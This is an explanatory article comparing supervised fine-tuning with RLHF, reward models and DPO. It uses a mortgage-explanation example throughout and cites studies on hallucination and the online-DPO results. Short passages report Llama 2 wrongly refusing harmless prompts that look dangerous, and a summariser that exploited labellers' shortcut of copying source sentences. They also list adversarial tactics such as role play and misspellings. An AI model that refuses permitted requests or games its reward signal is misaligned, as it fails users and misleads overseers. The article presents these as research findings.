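# Why language models are trained with human feedback and not only with written examples

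## How do supervised fine-tuning and RLHF train a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. One method for this further training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the model to copy example responses. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. A second network, trained on people's judgements about which of two responses is better, assigns the scores.

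SFT is much simpler and cheaper than RLHF, which needs extra data, at least one extra model and a less stable kind of optimisation. Developers nearly always run SFT first anyway, so RLHF adds to the work. Whether that extra work achieves anything that better examples could not depends on what each method changes in the model.

### From predicting text to copying examples

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying those probabilities along a text of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

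$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

To produce a response, the software picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it picks a special end token. This process is called sampling, and its randomness means that one prompt can yield many different responses. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one.

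Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the network's parameters to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. Researchers track this with perplexity, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) defines as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

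A model can get very good at predicting text and still be a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since a list of quiz questions is plausible text.

SFT deals with this by showing the model what answering looks like. Suppose a developer wants good responses to the prompt "explain a mortgage to a teenager". Someone has to write one, or get one from a stronger model. That response is a demonstration, and it might begin "A mortgage is a loan for buying a home." Training then minimises this loss:

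$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the demonstration, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The language model is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. Researchers call it the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible next action, in this case a token, a probability.

The loss is a sum of penalties, one per token. If the policy gave the demonstration's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, and at 1 it adds nothing. So if the policy gives "loan" a probability of only 0.3 after "A mortgage is a", the update raises it. Because probabilities must sum to one, this lowers the total probability of the alternatives, including words that would have begun an equally good explanation. The preceding words at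 every position are the contractor's, so the policy never has to continue from a sentence of its own.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, on different data. Lambert lists a few practical changes. The prompt's tokens don't count towards the loss, because the model doesn't need to get better at predicting users' questions. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is usually ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. Special marker tokens show where the prompt ends and the response starts.

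Fine-tuning also affects responses to prompts outside the dataset, because all prompts share one set of parameters. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model fine-tuned on question-answer pairs can respond to questions that the pairs don't directly cover. But in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) criticized the loss for not distinguishing between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. A model can incur as large a penalty for favouring "house" where the contractor wrote "home" as for favouring the wrong interest rate.

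### Turning comparisons into a score

RLHF can start from the same prompt without anyone writing an explanation of mortgages. The developer samples several responses from the model that SFT produced. Perhaps one compares a mortgage to borrowing money from your parents for a bike and paying back a bit extra. Another is accurate but full of terms like "amortisation". A third is friendly but wrongly describes the bank as renting you the house. A labeller reads and ranks them.

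Labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, ranked between four and nine responses at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of four contains six preference comparisons (this response is better than that one), and a ranking of nine contains 36. One reason to collect comparisons instead of ratings out of ten is that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers in early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). In that paper's synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical ratings.

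People also disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It isn't always clear whose opinion the labels are supposed to capture, either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labellers who stand in for the designers, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have authority as representatives of the public. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, claimed only to have matched the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

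The comparisons then train a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer, the one that produces token probabilities, has given way to a layer that outputs one number. Write that number as $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The labels contain no numbers, so the training needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

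$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_a)}}{e^{r(x,y_a)}+e^{r(x,y_b)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores imply a 50% chance of preference either way. A score difference of 1 implies a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 implies 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win.

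Disagreement is therefore part of the model from the start. If two labellers judge independently a pair whose scores differ by 1, the formula has them agreeing only about 61% of the time. (The 73% here and InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate are different quantities that happen to coincide.)

Training picks the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

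$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the bike analogy scores 1 point above the jargon and the labeller preferred it, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller preferred the jargon, the loss is 1.31, and repeated updates narrow the gap between the scores and eventually reverse it. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. To fix the otherwise arbitrary absolute level, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

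The developer ends up with a function that can score any response to any prompt, including responses no labeller has seen, at negligible cost compared with paying a labeller. Its scores for those unseen responses may be unreliable, but the next stage can't run without the function.

### Training on the policy's own responses

The last stage needs prompts but no human labels. The policy samples a complete response to each prompt, called a rollout, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts. Researchers call this on-policy training because the responses come from the current model.

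The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and responses $y$ sampled from the policy. RLHF differs most sharply from SFT here, because its responses change as the policy changes instead of staying fixed.

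The first term in the brackets is the reward model's score. Training on this term alone would push the policy toward whatever text scored highest, no matter what it looked like. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model that SFT produced. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce some response, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3 points.

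Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to produce only one type of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. In earlier experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only the style of a passage, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

How much $\beta$ matters is easier to see from the solution. If training could maximise $J$ perfectly, the resulting policy would be

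$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

RLHF reweights the responses that the reference model could already produce. With $\beta$ at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 7. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so when $\beta$ is small, the reward model's scores almost entirely determine which responses the trained model favors.

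Suppose the policy writes two new explanations of a mortgage for a teenager. The reward model gives 1.8 to one with a worked example about monthly payments and 0.3 to one that digresses into the history of banking. The update makes the first kind of response more likely and the second kind less likely, even though no person wrote or compared them. The second response is useful as an example of what to do less of, which SFT on good demonstrations doesn't provide. But the reward is less specific than a demonstration, which specifies every token. The algorithm has to spread a single number over a response that may run to hundreds of tokens.

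*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT as reproducing behaviour that people like, and RLHF as trying to recover the objective behind that behaviour and then optimising for it. As the paper points out, this aim assumes that a single number can express what the user wants and that a neural network can learn to approximate that number.

### Where the method came from

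RLHF began with tasks that people could judge but not demonstrate. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted simulated robots to learn movements such as a backflip. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, and hard for a person to demonstrate one using a body with many joints and a very non-human shape. But people can recognise the better of two attempts, so contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The robot learned its backflip from about an hour of these comparisons. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

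In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons, in each of which a labeller chose the best of four continuations, were enough to change the style of its prose. For summarising they used 60,000 comparisons, but the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained larger models to summarise, supervised the labellers much more closely, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

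Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT by applying the recipe to whatever customers asked. They used some 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 prompts with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for PPO. About 40 contractors supplied the labels. Labellers preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of a model trained with SFT alone. This three-stage pipeline became standard. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

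Training recipes have grown since then. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, as using about a million examples for SFT, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts without a model of human preferences.

### Other sources of reward

Tülu 3's final stage used verifiable rewards, which come from a check instead of a reward model. For example, the monthly payment on a £200,000 mortgage at 5% over 25 years is £1,169.18, so a short program can compare the policy's final figure with that and return 1 or 0. For code, the check is usually whether the program passes a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and its share of training has grown quickly. This method has no obvious way to score an explanation for a teenager, because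 there are many good answers and no single correct one.

A third source of reward is another AI model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Those choices are used to train a reward model, as human choices would be. In a more recent variant, a judge model scores each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt. For the mortgage question, the list might require that the response explain interest and mention that the lender can take the home if payments stop.

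Research on whether reinforcement learning beats imitation includes experiments with RLHF, verifiable rewards and AI judges, and a result from one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. RLHF combines practice on the policy's own responses with a score learned from human judgement. Training with verifiable rewards keeps the practice but drops the learned score. When it beats SFT on mathematics, the result supports training a model on its own attempts, but it is weak evidence that a reward model can be trusted on essays or advice. Experiments with an AI judge are closer to RLHF, but their labels have a different flaw. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise and more bias. Averaging over more labels reduces noise but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

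## Why can no set of written examples cover every good response?

A demonstration that begins "A mortgage is a loan for buying a home" could use "house" instead of "home", or "to buy" instead of "for buying", and similar swaps are possible throughout. An explanation with 30 places where two phrasings are interchangeable has $2^{30}$ versions, about 1.07 billion, without counting those that reorder the points or use a different analogy. A dataset will contain only one or a few of them.

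No dataset can cover every good response, however large the budget. It's less clear that this makes SFT work less well. Arguments for RLHF usually mix this point with others that have little to do with the number of good responses. For example, a teaching page by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists it alongside the lack of negative feedback and the cost of collecting an example of every behaviour. Each argument needs its own evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

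### A billion ways to explain a mortgage

The SFT loss is computed only on the version in the dataset. A policy that chooses evenly between the two phrasings at each of the 30 places always writes a good explanation, yet each choice adds 0.69 to the loss, or 20.8 in total. Memorising the writer's exact wording would bring that to zero. In a post on why language models need reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) added that the writer's phrasing may be hard for the model to learn when it can already produce an equally valid one. But Goldberg found this argument more intuitive than convincing, because SFT seems to work very well in practice.

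Part of the reason is that datasets have many writers. If half of them write "home" and half write "house", the loss is lowest when the policy gives each word a probability of 0.5. No policy can then average a loss below 20.8, and this minimum doesn't push the policy toward one wording. The pressure to memorise comes from training on a small dataset too many times.

A pretrained model has seen "home" and "house" in the same contexts many times and already gives both a reasonable probability. A written demonstration teaches it something more like "answer the question, plainly, at about this length", and that lesson carries over to prompts and phrasings outside the dataset. On this view, supervised fine-tuning only has to show the model which of the many kinds of text it can already write users want, so the examples don't need to include every good answer.

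In 2023, models were fine-tuned successfully on as few as 1,000 written examples, and it's hard to see how so few could have worked by covering the answers. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's team set aside millions of third-party examples and got notably better results from a smaller, higher-quality set, which they stopped collecting at 27,540. They likened this to LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned that year on 1,000 curated examples, with no reinforcement learning. A separate set of 1,000 examples, on questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, was enough for Llama 2 to handle dates sensibly across dozens of manual tests. LIMA is now old and a poor guide to how many examples a current model needs, since later recipes such as Tülu 3's use about a thousand times as many.

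One form of the counting argument holds. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that an unknown rule marks each answer as correct or incorrect, and that every demonstration is correct. Maximising likelihood, as SFT does, works if the demonstrators' habits come from a small known family, because the learner can then work out how they write. It can fail if only the rule for correctness is simple. If a question has a billion correct answers, a demonstrator might be choosing evenly from any non-empty subset of them, which allows $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}-1$ possible habits for that one question. The learner cannot realistically learn which habit the demonstrator has, and does not need to, because it needs only one good answer per question.

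But Joshi and colleagues give a different algorithm that succeeds with the same demonstrations. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules and doesn't depend on how many answers are correct. So having many correct answers is a reason to doubt the SFT loss in some settings, but isn't by itself a reason to collect human comparisons.

### The writers' mistakes and their ceiling

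Touvron and colleagues had a different complaint. Even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write, and a model that copies them learns the variation, including the worst of it. They also argued that the best annotators' writing ability caps the model's performance. People differ less when they compare two responses, so a reward model quickly learns to give bad ones a low score. (Why judging might be easier to learn than writing is a question for the next section.)

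A model trained on written examples reproduces the variation among them, because its loss is lowest when it matches how often the writers make each choice. Suppose ten people explain mortgages and each makes one mistake, all in different places. Nine of the ten writers get each of those places right, so the model with the lowest loss gets each one right with probability 0.9. Its explanations therefore contain one mistake on average, just as the writers' do.

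Copying can still beat every individual writer when their mistakes differ. If the choices are independent, about 35% of that policy's explanations contain none of the ten mistakes, while every writer made at least one. At a temperature of zero, the policy would pick the majority's version every time and avoid all ten. But copying doesn't help with a mistake that most of the writers share, and it doesn't train the policy to improve on what all of them wrote.

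Llama 2's developers examined 180 demonstrations by hand and found that samples from the SFT model were often competitive with the annotators' own text, so they moved effort from writing demonstrations to comparing responses. That finding is a good reason to stop collecting the same kind of example. Their evidence that RLHF took the model beyond the annotators' own writing is weaker. They show the worst responses disappearing from one version to the next, but the scores came from a reward model, and training had selected for high reward-model scores.

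The ceiling also applies only to copying human-written text, not to all copying. Until the fourth version of its RLHF model, the Llama 2 team used only rejection sampling. The model wrote several responses to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the model trained on it much as it would on a demonstration. No annotator wrote these examples, but the reward model had to choose them. Experiments address the separate question of how much a model can improve from better examples without a reward model.

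### Prompts nobody thought to include

A list of examples can also leave out some prompts entirely. This matters most for safety, where a model may handle thousands of ordinary requests well and still fail on an unusual one. Meta's annotators tried to provoke unsafe responses about crime, hateful or harmful acts, and medical, financial or legal advice, using tactics such as false premises, misspellings, role play and languages other than English. A user can combine these tactics, for example by asking for a scam email in misspelled Portuguese as part of a role play.

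Touvron and colleagues called safety "inherently a long-tail problem", and they switched entirely to RLHF after only a few thousand safety demonstrations. They said the model had generalised quickly from the demonstrations and was often writing more detailed safe responses than the average annotator, so they turned to RLHF to make its responses more nuanced. They didn't attribute the switch to rare cases that the demonstrations had missed, and they mentioned resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, only as a possible further benefit.

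They did test the effect on rare failures, by comparing a model whose RLHF stage included adversarial prompts with one whose RLHF stage didn't. The adversarial prompts thinned out the lowest safety scores and left helpfulness scores about where they were. But they report no third model that got the same prompts with written answers, so the test can't tell us whether demonstrations would have worked as well. (A reward model assigned these scores too.)

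Unusual prompts also led the model to refuse harmless requests, and it did so more often as Meta's team added safety data. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of a set of 210 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

RLHF also requires prompts. Llama 2's annotators still had to think up each adversarial request before comparing the responses. They didn't have to write the answer, so each rare case took less work. But RLHF has a real advantage on rare cases only if the reward model also scores responses accurately in cases that nobody thought of.

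### No examples of what to avoid

Suppose every written example about mortgages happens to describe a fixed-rate loan. A model trained on these examples could learn that all mortgages have fixed rates, and none of the examples would contradict this. A labeller could give a lower rating to a response that contained this error.

A careless teacher who only shows examples can mislead a learner by leaving out the important ones. If the learner can propose answers and the teacher has to say truthfully whether they're right, the teacher can no longer mislead the learner this way. Goldberg considered this the first convincing argument for reinforcement learning. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) similarly contrasts a mathematician's written proof, which certifies one correct answer and gives no information about any other, with a checker, which can test whatever proof the learner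 comes up with.

SFT isn't entirely without downward pressure, since raising the probability of one token lowers the rest. So could a developer get negative feedback for free, by treating the demonstration as the better response and the policy's own sample as the worse one? Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that in a simple (linear) version of this method the expected update is exactly the same as SFT's. Pushing down every sample equally has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one:

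$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which to change the parameters. The update pushes down likely responses more often and unlikely ones more strongly, and the two effects cancel. It helps to know which of the policy's responses are worse than the others. In RLHF that information comes from the reward model, so the argument about negative feedback holds only to the extent that the reward model accurately scores responses that no labeller has read.

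### Facts the model doesn't know

The argument that Goldberg thought decisive came from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman divided hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, into two kinds. In the first, the model completes a pattern, for instance by continuing from its own earlier mistake or failing to express uncertainty. In the second, it guesses wrong.

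The effect of a written example depends on what the model already knows. In one dataset, the answer to the question "Where is Benedict located?" is Hubbard County. When researchers put the question to a Google model called PaLM 2-S, its guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. If a developer trains that model on the correct answer, it may memorise this one fact, which does little good, or it may learn to name a place even when it doesn't know the answer. The same example would be harmless for a model that already knew about Benedict. Goldberg concluded that because developers don't know what a model knows, they can't avoid this problem with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and must use reinforcement learning, in which made-up answers eventually score badly.

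The Benedict example comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the harm directly. They asked PaLM 2-S each question many times and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it got worse at questions it used to answer correctly. After long training on only unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had originally answered reliably was 55.8%, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on facts it already recalled reliably.

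Correct demonstrations can do damage, but most of it was avoidable within SFT. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, examples with facts the model didn't know were roughly neutral, because the model hadn't learned most of them yet. Filtering out those examples also removed most of the risk. This weakens Goldberg's claim that developers can't tell what a model knows, at least for short factual questions, which they can ask the model repeatedly. Checking this for a long essay containing dozens of facts would be much harder.

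It's also unclear whether the model was learning to guess. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared that explanation with another, in which new facts interfere with similar ones the model has stored. They taught small models invented facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on unknown facts teaches guessing, both kinds of name should reduce accuracy on old facts by similar amounts. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced it by 39 percentage points and the random labels by at most 4.

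That is strong evidence for interference. It also suggests a remedy. In their main experiment, a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. Other remedies have had mixed results. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports fewer hallucinations after adding a few known facts late in training, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that mixing old knowledge back in only partly prevented the damage.

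However, Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, and Schulman and Goldberg were at least as worried about questions it could never answer. The evidence on those questions is more favourable to their argument. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples. This suggests a fix that needs no reinforcement learning, which is to attach "I don't know" to those examples instead.

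Reinforcement learning also has trouble teaching a model to say "I don't know", as Goldberg admitted. A policy that never says it can't be rewarded for saying it, so developers may have to teach the phrase with SFT first. The reward also has to make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the policy is more than 75% likely to be right. If wrong answers lose nothing, guessing is always the better choice. A reward model can itself be wrong about facts, and *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* found that such errors can significantly undermine training for accuracy. This argument therefore supports matching the training to what the model knows, but it doesn't show that developers must use reinforcement learning, which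 is only one way to do that.

### Continuing its own text

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model never continues from its own text, but it must do so when it answers a user. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. They worry that an early mistake could leave the model continuing from text unlike any of the written examples, and that it would then make more mistakes.

In the worst case, one error makes every later token wrong too. If the policy has a 0.1% chance of making its first error at each token, a 500-token response would then contain about 107 wrong tokens on average, compared with 0.5 if errors didn't affect later tokens. A 1,000-token response would contain about 368. Language models rarely fail this way, perhaps because pretraining includes plenty of flawed text.

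Researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice, according to *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Theory doesn't settle the question. The error from maximising likelihood need not grow with the length of the response if some setting of the model's parameters fits the demonstrations exactly. Otherwise, it can exceed the best achievable error by a factor proportional to length, even without exposure bias. Log loss adds up over tokens without limit, so a rare prompt that the model gets badly wrong at every token can outweigh all the common prompts, and fitting it makes the model worse on them. For a simple kind of model with only two possible tokens, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that gets more out of the same examples, reducing the factor to roughly the square root of the length.

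RLHF removes the mismatch because the policy trains on its own text. The traditional explanation for why this helps is that the learner sees its mistakes and learns to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much for language models. A drifting car can steer back into its lane, but a language model can't delete a token it has written unless it is given a way to backtrack. It can write "actually, that's wrong" and start again, as reasoning models do at length before they answer. In a short reply, though, the user still sees a wrong interest rate in the first sentence. On-policy training could still help by making that first mistake less likely, which is a different benefit from learning to recover.

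If a developer bought ten times as many demonstrations from the same writers, they would cover more of the rare prompts and more of the alternative phrasings. But the writers' shared mistakes would remain, and the model would still be training on text it hadn't written, with no information about which of its own responses were bad. The problem of unknown facts could get worse, because more demonstrations would probably contain more facts that the model doesn't know.

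## Why would a learned reward apply to responses nobody wrote?

A reward model learns from comparisons of some thousands of responses, and then has to score many more that no labeller has read. If its scores were accurate only for responses close to the labelled ones, RLHF would lack guidance in much the same places as SFT. The main argument that RLHF avoids this limit has three premises: the rule for judging a response is simpler than the rule for writing one, a simpler rule takes less data to learn, and reinforcement learning can then use the learned rule to train a model to write, with computation instead of more labels.

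Researchers call the difference in difficulty between the two tasks the generation-verification gap.

### Checking a route and finding one

To judge a route through a maze on a 20-by-20 grid, you only need to check whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Swamy and colleagues, who tested this argument in detail, point out that a learner could pick up that rule from some comparisons in which a successful route beats an unsuccessful one. To learn directly how to escape from any starting point, it would need comparisons that establish the best direction in each of the 400 cells. Once a program has learned the rule, it can try routes, score them and adjust until it can escape from anywhere, which takes computing time but no further comparisons.

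Judging an explanation of a mortgage might likewise be simpler than writing one. The description "correct, short and free of jargon" covers the many possible phrasings of a good explanation. To produce one, the writer has to choose each word so that it fits the words before it and still allows a good ending.

The claim here is that a network given a fixed set of comparisons will learn to judge responses better than it learns to write them. The early backflip experiments were based on a different claim, about what labellers find easy.

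The idea is older than language models. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied how to infer a reward function from optimal behaviour, and called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line in an example about self-driving cars. A driver makes thousands of small decisions, but a few priorities (get there, don't hit anything, obey the speed limit) explain most of them and still apply on a road the driver has never used.

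Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward, though. A reward function that gives every response zero makes any behaviour optimal. Comparisons rule that function out, because it would mean labellers choose between responses at random. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) describes RLHF as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but attributes its advantage over SFT to compounding errors (the exposure-bias argument) rather than to a simpler rule.

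The older argument also depended on the reward coming from a small set of candidates, such as weighted sums of a few features. A reward model is a neural network, often as large as the policy and started from the same checkpoint. (InstructGPT's was smaller, with 6 billion parameters against the policy's 175 billion.) Nothing obvious in a reward model's design limits it to simple rules.

### The reward model adds no information

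Swamy and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which is that a reward model is computed from the comparisons, so it can only lose information about people's preferences, and sampling from the policy can't create any. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that if you compute B from A, B can't contain more information than A about anything else. The averages from a survey, for instance, contain no information about the respondents that isn't in their original answers.

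So why not skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons? Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does exactly that. It starts from the formula for the best possible policy under RLHF, written here with its normalising constant:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

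$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and putting the result into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

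The policy now also serves as a reward model. Its implied reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely it is than the reference model to write that response. Before training, the two models are identical, so every implied reward is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the policy 20 times as likely to write the bike analogy that the labeller preferred, and a twentieth as likely to write the jargon-filled version. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implied rewards are about 0.3 and −0.3, which correspond to a 65% chance that a labeller prefers the analogy. Training has lowered the loss to 0.44 without a separate reward model or new samples.

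### Why the two routes should end in the same place

Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under ideal conditions. Suppose the reward model and the policy's implied reward can express exactly the same set of scoring functions. Both methods choose the function from that set that makes the labellers' choices most probable, so both choose the same one. RLHF then searches for the policy that is optimal for that function. The DPO derivation shows that this is the policy whose implied reward equals the function, and DPO finds that policy in a single step.

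The result holds for any number of comparisons, whichever responses they cover, but it requires perfect optimisation. When training also keeps the policy near a reference model, the network must be able to represent the best conceivable policies.

### The experiment

They then checked whether this holds in practice, using forum posts and summaries from the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues had built. They fine-tuned models from the Pythia family on about 117,000 written summaries, and each fine-tuned model became the starting point for both routes. On the direct route, they trained it with DPO on about 93,000 comparisons. On the other route, they used the same comparisons to train a reward model, which also started from the fine-tuned model. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy was trained with DPO to prefer the top summary to the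 bottom one. Researchers call this online DPO.

Both routes therefore used the same loss, optimiser and settings, and differed only in their training pairs. The on-policy training was mild, because the policy generated all its samples in one batch instead of generating new ones after each update.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each summary with one that a person had written. The win rate is the share of posts for which it preferred the model's summary, averaged over three training runs:

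| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass through the comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat one pass of ordinary DPO by 4.5 to 9.6 points. In another test, reported in the first version of the paper, online DPO kept an advantage of 10 to 12 points as the fraction of comparisons used was reduced. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. With 600 test posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smallest gap in the table isn't very certain by itself.

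The bottom row is the hardest to reconcile with the theorem, because the smaller DPO model had already trained on every comparison and still gained almost 10 points from a reward model trained on the same ones. The reward model must have learned something from the comparisons that the policy hadn't.

However, DPO alone raised the smaller model from 26.2% to 49.7%. Most of the improvement over SFT came from adding comparisons, without a separate reward model or samples from the current policy. The experiment measures how much a developer who already has comparisons gains by using a reward model, but it does not compare comparisons with extra demonstrations that cost the same to collect.

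### Explanations that didn't hold up

Longer training doesn't seem to fully explain online DPO's advantage. When online DPO started from the SFT model, it took the same number of steps as ordinary DPO, and a second pass of ordinary DPO recovered only 2.5 points of the 6.4-point gap. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the advantage was specific to GPT-4o's judgments. They measured how well each policy fitted the comparisons while staying close to the reference model, which doesn't involve GPT-4o, and online DPO still did better.

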